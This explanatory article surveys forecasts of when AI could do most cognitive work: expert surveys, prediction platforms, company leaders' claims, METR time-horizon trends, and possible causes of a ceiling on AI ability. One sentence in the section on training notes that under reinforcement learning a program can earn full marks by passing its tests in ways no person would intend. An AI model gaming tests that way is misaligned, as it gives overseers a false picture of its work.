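# When AI could do most cognitive work, and whether its abilities have a ceiling above the human level

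## What the forecasts and the ceiling claims refer to

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, prove theorems and draft reports, work that employers until recently had to hire people to do. This raises the questions of when AI could do most cognitive labour, and whether its abilities will level off near those of a human professional, somewhat above them, or only at far higher limits. Cognitive labour, which many writers call knowledge work, is paid work that needs no physical action beyond using a computer or talking. A ceiling is a level of ability that AI does not pass, whatever the cause.

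Published forecasts of when AI could do most cognitive work differ by decades, partly because forecasters disagree about the pace of progress and partly because they use similar names for different events. Claims about a ceiling also refer to different things. Some people expect training data to run out, while others calculate the least energy a computer can use, and these two limits are far apart.

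### Capability, cost and use

An AI system would pass a capability threshold in accountancy if it could prepare a company's tax return, a cost threshold if it could do so for less than an accountant charges, and a use threshold if companies handed their returns over to it. These thresholds can be years apart.

Surveys of AI researchers mostly concern what AI could do rather than whether it will be used. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round of a survey series by the research group AI Impacts. The survey defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it in less than a year, whether or not it would choose to. The broadest questions also included a cost condition and the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

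How long a capable AI system remains more expensive than a person depends on how fast its running costs fall. In *From AGI to ASI*, Google DeepMind researchers Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, so a job costing $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. At that rate, a system five times as expensive as a worker would match the worker's cost in about 14 months. This applies to work that today's systems can already do. The researchers note that more capable systems may need much more computing power.

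AI companies have gone furthest in using AI for their own work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code merged into the company's codebase in November 2026. For OpenAI's research organisation, it gives a figure of 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. Anthropic's figure covers only the writing of code, and someone still has to decide what to build.

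Elsewhere, use can lag far behind capability. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) discusses a survey in which economists expected significant AI progress but no major break in economic trends. He points to the long delays between the arrival of steam power or electricity and their full economic effect, and to sectors where human labour remains the bottleneck. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in their survey for Anthropic, *The AI expectations gap*. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said a task takes them a quarter of the time or less with it, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. The two groups do different work, so slow adoption may not explain the whole gap.

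### The definitions behind the dates

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the first report in the AI Impacts series, introduced much-quoted definitions of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives dates for two other milestones in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026): a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records.

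Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts, has two AGI questions. One, *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised*, is about what the site calls "weakly general AI". The other, harder question is about the "first general AI system" and has a copy on another forecasting site, Manifold, titled *When will the first general AI system be devised*. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* lists tests from both questions. *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, from the company FutureSearch, compares many people's forecasts under a single wording.

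| Definition | Source | What AI must beat | On how much of the work | Cost condition | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Grace and colleagues | Human workers | Every task | Cheaper than people | Included |
| FAOL | Grace and colleagues | Human workers | Every occupation | Cheaper than people | Included |
| SAR | Lifland and colleagues | A team of the best human AI researchers, working without AI | AI research | None stated | Excluded |
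| TED-AI | Lifland and colleagues | Top human experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks | None stated | Excluded |
| AGI (expert panel) | Forecasting Research Institute | The 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | At least 90% of useful non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation | At most five times human labour | Excluded |
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus | Fixed test scores | A short list, including school mathematics and an Atari game | None | Excluded |
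| First general AI system | Manifold (copy) | Fixed tests | A short list, including a two-hour conversation with suspicious judges and the assembly of a model car | None | Included |
| Automatable cognitive labour | FutureSearch | Humans, on quality and speed | "Most" purely cognitive labour | Cheaper than people | Excluded |

Some of the forecasts are loosely worded. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog objected that "virtually all cognitive tasks" means little until someone specifies how many tasks "virtually" leaves out. The reader compared it to predicting when spaceships will fly at "almost" the speed of light, where 99% is much harder to reach than 98%. FutureSearch admits that its definition fits the views of some forecasters on its chart only loosely.

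The forecasts also depend on the rules for settling each question. The expert panel forecasts the year in which more than half of its own members will agree that AGI exists, and that agreement could come well after a system first meets the definition. On Metaculus, a confident and credible statement by a system's developers can be enough to settle the question.

"AGI" also has no fixed level of ability. Genewein and colleagues use it for a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, a far lower bar than the panel's. Definitions of superintelligence, the usual word for AI far above the best humans, vary just as much. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines it as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues require a system to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who have ten years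 and the technology of 2010, and to do so perhaps ten times faster. They also refer to a formal measure, universal intelligence, which averages performance over all computable tasks.

### One imagined system

Suppose a system can do 90% of an accountant's tasks, and gets each right 80% of the time, for less than the accountant's pay. It can reconcile accounts and draft tax returns, but it cannot count stock in a client's warehouse or judge whether a struggling firm will survive the year.

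An AI system that does nine tenths of an accountant's job and gets four returns in five right falls short of HLMI and FAOL, because it can't do the rest of that job or everything other jobs require. It also falls short of TED-AI, since a top accountant gets far more than four returns in five right. SAR and weakly general AI don't involve accounting, so a system could meet either definition and still be very bad at bookkeeping. The criteria for the first general AI system include building a model car.

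The system comes closer to meeting the panel's definition. That definition excludes physical tasks such as stock-counting, so the system covers at least the required 90% of the accountant's remaining tasks. But it must also do them better than an accountant in the top tenth of the profession, and at 80% reliability it almost certainly doesn't. A commercial system would have to meet the same standard in every other mainly non-physical occupation. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, uses a similar but less demanding definition, under which AI must do more than 90% of all economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Because this definition pools tasks across occupations, AI could fail at a few whole occupations and still meet it.

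FutureSearch's wording is the most generous. Ninety per cent counts as "most" of the job. Speed and cost are not obstacles, but quality is one unless a person checks the output.

How much the missing 20% matters depends on how the tasks are connected. If closing the monthly accounts takes ten steps in a row, each with an 80% chance of being right, and nobody corrects errors along the way, the whole job will be right about 11% of the time. For the whole job to be right 80% of the time, each step would need a success rate of about 98%. If errors are easy to spot, the system can try again, and at least one of two independent attempts at a step will be right 96% of the time. An accounting firm might therefore start using the system, with staff reviewing its drafts, before AI has met any of the eight definitions.

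A forecaster with a consistent view of AI progress can give dates decades apart for "most cognitive labour" and "every task". Suppose she expects this system next year. Her date for "most cognitive labour" depends on how quickly reliability rises and how well the success carries over to other office jobs. Her date for "every task" depends on the last task in the economy that AI learns to do, which may depend on progress in robotics.

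Wording can produce such gaps even when the questions ask nearly the same thing. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Yet Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports 50% dates of 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL in the latest AI Impacts round, which researchers answered in December 2024. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in 2023 and do not know the reason. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to think about specific occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon. Some may also have considered physical work only when they read "occupations", or estimated when occupations would be automated rather than when they could be, despite the instruction. None of this shows which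 date is the better forecast.

### How the systems learn and how forecasters measure them

Most of the systems in question are language models. A developer first trains a large neural network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of mostly human writing, by adjusting the network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Further training on selected examples and practice tasks turns this predictor into a usable assistant. The numbers then normally stay fixed while people use it.

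In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and a score determines how it changes, with no example to copy. A program the system writes can earn full marks by passing its tests, even if no person would have written it that way. Genewein and colleagues report that later training stages, which often use artificial tasks of this kind, have begun to use as much computing power as text prediction, or more.

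METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. In May 2026, METR found an 80% horizon of about three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This means the model succeeded four times in five on software tasks that take a skilled person about three hours, however long the model itself took. The horizon may be different for other kinds of work, such as preparing tax returns.

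The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, into a single score for each model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Models are rarely all tested on the same benchmarks, and old benchmarks become too easy, so the method places models and benchmarks on one common scale. Points on that scale don't translate directly into the share of a person's job that a model could do.

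Effective compute is computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. If a new method needs a third of the computation for the same result, it has the same effect as tripling the number of chips. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly gains of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from higher spending and 3 times from better algorithms, and round the product down to tenfold growth a year. They also cite an estimate of a sixfold yearly gain from algorithms, which would double the total.

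### What could cause a ceiling

AI progress can slow without reaching a ceiling. Suppose each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the step before. Ability then rises at a steady pace as long as effective compute grows tenfold a year, and starts to flatten only when that growth slows. The level at which ability stops rising, if it does, depends on what causes the slowdown.

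Physics and computation set the most distant limits on AI's abilities. Signals cannot travel faster than light, erasing information requires a minimum amount of energy, and some problems have no fast general solution. These limits also apply to people, and they give no reason to expect a ceiling at the human level. Nerve signals, for example, travel more than a million times more slowly than light.

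A shortage of inputs could stop progress much sooner. Developers may run short of chips, electricity, money or new text, or research may get harder faster than they can add effort. Such a shortage would hold AI at whatever level it had reached, whether below human professionals or far above them. More supply, or a method that needs less, would raise the ceiling.

After an accident, for example, governments or companies could also deliberately stop AI development at any level of ability, including one near the human level. Forecasts often leave out this possibility. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown when they forecast the date of SAR, though they argue in the same post that a slowdown is urgent.

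Sometimes the task itself limits how well it can be done. Once a set of accounts balances and every entry is correct, a more intelligent accountant cannot make it more correct. Other tasks, such as forecasting the weather far ahead, depend on facts that nobody can measure precisely enough. Where good professionals already come close to the best possible result, the quality of AI's work will level off near theirs, though AI may still be much faster and cheaper. A ceiling on balancing accounts is not evidence of a ceiling in mathematics or chip design.

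The training method is the cause most likely to hold AI near the human level across many fields at once. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* lists arguments, mostly from before 2020, that current methods would not reach the human level because the resulting systems would lack common sense or an understanding of causes. Some of the evidence is out of date, such as the lack of progress on open-ended question answering, which language models now do routinely. The newer worry is that a system trained on human writing inherits human concepts and cannot form its own. Lerchner, one of the DeepMind researchers, calls this the abstraction barrier. Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but only on text limited to the science before Newton, and think it highly improbable that it would reason its way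 to general relativity. A related difficulty is that if people have to judge the answers, it is unclear how training would reward an answer better than they can recognise.

Even so, they consider a plateau at or near human intelligence unlikely, at least for groups of AI systems. Developers can copy a trained system, run it faster and have the copies share what they learn. A million copies of a model as capable as an accountant would still be no better than one accountant at any single judgement, but they would outnumber the accountants at any firm and could all read the same file in seconds.

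## Expert surveys, prediction platforms and individual forecasts

AI Impacts gets its dates for HLMI and FAOL by surveying researchers who recently published at leading AI conferences, whom it contacts by email. Half of them see three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and say in how many years the milestone will be that likely to have been reached. The other half see three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and give the probability that the milestone will be reached by each. Grace and colleagues then fit a gamma distribution, a smooth curve that starts at zero and can stretch far into the future, to each person's answers. They average all the curves, and the published date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

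AI Impacts has run the survey four times. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the number of respondents in each round.

| When researchers answered | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

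Some articles give the 2022 survey's date for HLMI as 2059, the figure in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). AI Impacts published the latest round only in September 2026, so its answers predate nearly two years of progress.

The HLMI date barely moved between 2016 and 2022. It then came forward by 13 years in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The dates for particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, moved much less. The average date for 32 tasks included in both rounds came forward by only one year. Most of those tasks were less than ten years away, which makes a one-year change more significant, but the HLMI date still moved further in proportion. Perhaps ChatGPT changed researchers' sense of where the field was going more than their view of any one problem.

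*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes a "moving horizon" in which forecasters keep placing AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever the year, though the data for this are limited. AI Impacts' respondents don't fit that pattern. In 2016 they put HLMI 45 years away, and at the end of 2024 their date of 2042 was 18 years away. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) had already reported a similar median, 2040 to 2050, from experts who answered in 2012 and 2013. However, it asked about machines that could do most professions as well as a typical person, which is a much easier standard than the AI Impacts standard of every task.

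### How much researchers disagree

Averaging respondents' probability curves can produce a precise date even when the respondents disagree widely. Suppose half are sure that HLMI will arrive within 20 years, and the other half are sure it will take more than a century. The average curve reaches 50% by year 20 and then stays flat until at least year 100. If a few people move from the first group to the second, the published date can jump by more than 80 years, even though almost everyone's view is unchanged.

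Real answers are less extreme than this, but they vary widely. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalyses the 2023 data to show the range of individual curves, giving the HLMI and FAOL answers equal weight. With this weighting, the median expert gave a 20% chance that all tasks or occupations would be automated by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. For 2048, a quarter of the experts gave a probability of 1% or less and another quarter gave 60% or more. The larger sample in 2023 made the average more certain than in 2022, but Grace and colleagues point out that the respondents did not agree with each other any more than before.

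The format of the question also affects the forecasts. In 2023, people asked how many years it would take for HLMI to reach fixed probabilities put a 50% chance 17 years away, while people asked how likely it was by fixed dates put it 34 years away. The 2047 figure combines both sets of answers.

### Why tasks and occupations give different dates

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates was 104 years in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in the latest round. Several explanations for the gap can be checked against the 2023 figures.

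The HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, but this explains only a small part of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. Respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, which implies roughly 30% by 2037. They gave FAOL a 10% chance by 2037. For the instruction to account for that difference, they would have to expect a two-in-three chance that some disaster stops the research within 14 years, and hardly anyone believes that.

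The choice between fixed probabilities and fixed dates can't explain the gap between the FAOL and HLMI forecasts either, because AI Impacts used both formats for both questions. The fitted curves may contribute to the gap. The fixed-date questions usually stop at 50 years, while the average FAOL curve reaches 50% after 93 years. A respondent who gives FAOL a 30% chance within 50 years hasn't given a probability for 2116, so it is inferred from the shape of the curve. But the curves only widen a difference that is already in the answers. At the 10% mark, which requires much less extrapolation, FAOL was 14 years away and HLMI was four.

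Individual researchers may not be contradicting themselves either. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 answered the one about full automation of labor (FAOL). AI Impacts gave many questions to only a random subset of respondents, so most may never have had to reconcile the two.

The order of the questions looks like a better explanation. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents had to name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and say when that would happen. Someone who has just been thinking about the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date for all jobs. The HLMI question also covers the hardest task, but respondents weren't asked to think about that task first. AI Impacts could test this explanation by asking another group to name the last task to be automated before giving a date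 for HLMI.

Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it, and extended that pace forward. The median estimate was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. A median across areas doesn't show when the slowest area will reach human level, so it can't show whether the HLMI or FAOL date is right. But HLMI requires AI to do every task, including physical ones, so a researcher who expects it in 2042 should expect AI to be able to do most cognitive work sooner.

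### Who answers, and who doesn't

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 2,778 replies from 18,459 working email addresses, a response rate of 15%. According to Portfolio, 2,052 of 19,874 people (10%) replied in the latest round, and AI Impacts kept 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts defends itself by mentioning another large survey with a response rate of 4%. A rate of 10% compares well with that, but the comparison doesn't show that the people who replied think like those who didn't.

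Grace and colleagues checked whether response rates in the 2023 survey differed between groups of researchers, and mostly found that they didn't. This is reassuring about traits that AI Impacts could know for everyone it invited, but it doesn't show whether people who think about AGI a lot were more likely to answer. A commenter on an AI Impacts post suggested inviting a random 4,000 researchers instead and offering each of them $100 to respond, which would probably bring in more of the reluctant ones. The commenter also hoped this would cost less than the roughly $138,000 paid to participants in 2023, but it would cost more if over about 1,400 people replied.

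The biases may pull in opposite directions. People who are excited about AI may be more likely both to reply and to give early dates. But AI Impacts thinks its latest sample has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it draws on. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, in which academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company staff. Including more company researchers would therefore probably make the forecast dates earlier. The forecasts might not be more accurate, though, since people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to take jobs at those companies.

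Changes between survey rounds are probably more reliable than the forecast dates, as long as similar people respond each time. AI Impacts widened its invitations from two publication venues to six in 2023, but respondents from the new venues held similar opinions to those from the old ones, so the wider sample doesn't explain the 13-year shift.

Other surveys ask researchers about methods. In an early 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, 76% of 475 respondents said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Researchers can hold this view and still expect AGI early if they also expect new methods soon, as some evidently do. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026, in which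 52% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. Yet 22% said AGI already existed and a further 44% expected it within five years, so at least 18% must have believed both that it needed a breakthrough and that it already existed or would within five years. The sample is small, and the definition of AGI, a system that matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, is fairly loose.

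### The expert panel and Metaculus

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people repeatedly, which makes it easier to see when individuals change their minds. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

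The experts' median answers were an 80% chance of AGI this century and, if it does arrive this century, an even chance that it arrives by 2050. News reports tend to omit that condition. Together, the two answers imply only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The overall probability reaches 50% in about 2057 or 2058, assuming it rises in a straight line between the experts' figures. This calculation is rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

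The panel's experts also estimated what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the world looked most like the rapid scenario, and their average answer was 23%. Wladawsky-Berger repeats a misreading of this result, that the average expert saw only a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. A comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* notes that the institute corrected its wording after criticism. An expert who was certain that the evidence in 2030 would be ambiguous and split the panel could answer 23% without giving any probability of rapid progress.

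Metaculus takes forecasts from anyone with an account and recalculates the combined forecast whenever someone enters a new one. On 26 July 2026, its question list showed a median of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the harder "first general AI system". TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) gives a Metaculus median of 2033 for early 2026, with a 25% chance by 2029, and puts the 2020 median at about 50 years away. The article misreports AI Impacts' 2023 date, so its 2020 figure is only a rough guide. Metaculus forecasts have not moved steadily in one direction, and the predicted date moved later during 2025.

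The forecasts for jobs on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* are far less dramatic. In October 2026, forecasters there expected total US employment to be up 1% in 2027, down 0.5% in 2030 and down 4% in 2035. These forecasts may differ from Metaculus' forecast of general AI by 2032 because different people answered, and because a system can pass the AGI question's tests before many employers have any use for it. One forecaster on the hub points to photographic processing workers, whose numbers took five years to halve after digital cameras had made the job more or less obsolete. The forecasters still expect large cuts among lawyers and software developers, and they expect unemployment among new graduates to more than double between 2025 and 2035.

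### Named forecasters and company leaders

FutureSearch tracks 15 forecasts from people and groups who have published at least two dates. Between 2023 and early 2025, most of these forecasters moved their dates earlier, with the researcher Tamay Besiroglu the main exception. During 2025, several moved their dates later, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the Metaculus community, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Only the writer Benjamin Todd moved his date earlier that year. Between January and April 2026, everyone who published a change moved their date earlier.

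These swings partly follow the news. Kokotajlo and Lifland helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI overtakes people in 2027. In February 2026, the *AI 2027* team judged that progress had run at about two thirds of the scenario's pace and put AGI between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). FutureSearch links the later turn towards earlier dates to rapid progress at Anthropic. It also raises a problem with forecasters who keep revising their dates in the same direction, since someone who expects to bring their date forward next month already has a reason to do so today.

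FutureSearch chose people for the chart who publish precise dates, so they aren't a random sample. It says it prefers them because it thinks they have the best track records. It also rounds the forecasts to four points in time, which can make changes look closer together in time than they were.

A single person's forecast can span almost as wide a range of dates as a survey. In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives an even chance that AI will actually be doing half of all knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them, which would put his central guess for that level of use somewhere in the 2040s.

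All of these forecasts predate a report of 5 November 2026, in which METR estimated that AI development at Anthropic was running at very roughly twice its earlier pace. Five days later, Lifland and colleagues wrote that SAR would probably arrive in 2027. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a similar shift among other prominent people in AI safety, and reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but called for much more and better evidence. Most of the people in the article belong to a small circle and read the same report, so any changes they made to their forecasts because of it count as one piece of evidence.

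Company leaders generally give earlier dates than anyone else. Wladawsky-Berger puts the range for human-level AI at 2026 to 2029. At Davos in January 2026, as Observer reports, Amodei said that AI was six to 12 months from handling most software engineering from start to finish. TechBullion lists several more claims from early 2026:

- Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, expected human-level performance on most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months.
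- Elon Musk expected AGI by the end of 2026, having earlier predicted it for 2025.
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave about a 50% chance by 2030.

AI company leaders see new models before anyone outside their companies does. They also raise money from investors who need to believe that the technology will soon be very valuable, so their predicted dates need checking against results more than most forecasters' do.

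### Forecasts that have come due

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts, including his own as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, with about 18 months of results. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that AI experts did somewhat better, and that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades prominent public predictions, had settled five predictions by 4 September 2026 and marked four of them wrong, all for being too early.

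| Forecast | Who made it | What happened | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 | Todd |
| 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | Median panel expert | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |
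| $90 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |
| AI writes 90% of code by 2025 | Amodei | Missed | AI Forecast Ledger |
| AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Musk | Missed | AI Forecast Ledger |
| AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Sam Altman of OpenAI | Missed | AI Forecast Ledger |
| Radiologists obsolete by 2021 | Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | Missed | AI Forecast Ledger |

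Both scorers chose which forecasts to count, and they chose different kinds. The forecasts that underestimated the pace of progress are mostly about test scores and revenue, while those that overestimated it are mostly about AI taking over people's work. Todd also notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. So AI has improved at tests faster than informed people expected, but its effects on jobs have come more slowly than some of the most famous people in the field predicted.

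Amodei's prediction was closer to correct than the table suggests. By Anthropic's count, AI was writing 90% of the company's own code by November 2026, about a year after his deadline, though his prediction was about code in general. Ten months earlier, according to Observer, the head of Anthropic's programming tool had already put the share at "pretty much 100%". The two figures may measure different things, but the discrepancy is a good reason to ask how a company arrives at a number before relying on it. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders promise within six months takes six to 18 months.

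The biggest surprise has been in mathematics. According to Todd, the median researcher in the December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the seven. Mathematicians have not yet confirmed the solution, and doing so could take years. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

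He attributes his errors to two mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one held. He also misjudged early gains on benchmarks. When scores are low, a rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, and the same amount of progress would then take a score from 10% to 20%, not 12%.

But AI researchers also seem to have expected some advances too early. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in 2016, respondents in later rounds, six or seven years on, gave later dates for 15.

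The most important forecasts here, such as 2042 for HLMI or 2050 for AGI, cannot be tested for many years. Forecasters have underestimated progress on benchmarks: Todd expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, but it was at 94% more than three years before then. These errors don't justify bringing the HLMI and AGI dates forward by the same amount, because FrontierMath is a fixed list of problems with known answers, unlike an accountant's job. The record is a good reason to doubt slow forecasts of test scores, but it is evidence about when AI could do most cognitive work only to the extent that progress on tests carries over to that work.

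## Forecasts from measured performance on work tasks

Another way to forecast when AI will automate cognitive labour is to measure what AI systems can do now and extend the trend. The measure needs units that also apply to work. A percentage on a mathematics test does not obviously translate into office work, but METR's time horizon is measured in hours of a skilled person's work, so a forecaster can estimate when it will reach a month or a year.

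### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One three-second task is to pick which of four files is a shell script, a type of small program. A task of just under an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and an eight-hour task is to make a trading simulation run 30 times faster. METR timed skilled professionals on the tasks and defined each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. METR estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no usable times.

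Each AI model then attempts every task about eight times, and software scores the results. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the model's successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the length of the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 80%. For the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

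OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's values for later models: 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In May 2026, METR added a preview of Claude Mythos, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

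METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable because its original suite had too few tasks that long. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks available, so its 12-hour estimate had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR has since added much longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially.

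Estimates of how fast the horizon grows depend on the years they cover. Kwa and colleagues found that it doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, for models from 2019 to early 2025. METR's revision of January 2026, which used 228 tasks, put the doubling time at 89 days for models since 2024. Newsroom America's figure of about four months lies between the two. In a year, the horizon grows by a factor of about 3.3 if it doubles every seven months, 8 if it doubles every four months, and about 17 if it doubles every 89 days.

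*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January figures, links the faster growth to reinforcement learning. AI companies could quickly multiply their spending on it while it was a small part of the total, but not for long once it is a large part. The post therefore predicted a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027, though it noted that AI might speed up research instead. METR's estimate that the pace at Anthropic has doubled suggests that AI is speeding up research. The estimate's range is about 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

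The doubling times are more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) accepts that time horizons have grown exponentially but questions whether every doubling represents the same amount of progress. It finds that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are all about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nobody yet knows how much harder a 2,000-hour task is for AI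 than a 20-hour one.

### Extending the trend to a month and a year

Kwa and colleagues chose a work-month of 167 hours as their target. New employees often become useful after about a month, so a system with that horizon might be able to learn how a company works, as a new employee does. Their central estimate for reaching the target was mid-2029 if the trend since 2019 continued, and about two years earlier if the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 did. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's trend to a work-year of 2,000 hours, with the warning that the resulting dates don't predict when AI will replace software products.

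The newer figures bring these dates forward. Going from 12 hours to 167 is a 14-fold increase, or 3.8 doublings. That takes 15 months from February 2026 at four months per doubling, and 27 months at seven. Reaching 2,000 hours takes 7.4 doublings, which is 30 months at the faster rate and 52 at the slower one. The 80% dates in this table assume that the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, or 2.4 hours in February 2026.

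| Task length | Success rate | Four-month doublings | Seven-month doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-week (40 hours) | 50% | September 2026 | February 2027 |
| Work-week (40 hours) | 80% | June 2027 | June 2028 |
| Work-month (167 hours) | 50% | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| Work-month (167 hours) | 80% | February 2028 | August 2029 |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 50% | July 2028 | May 2030 |
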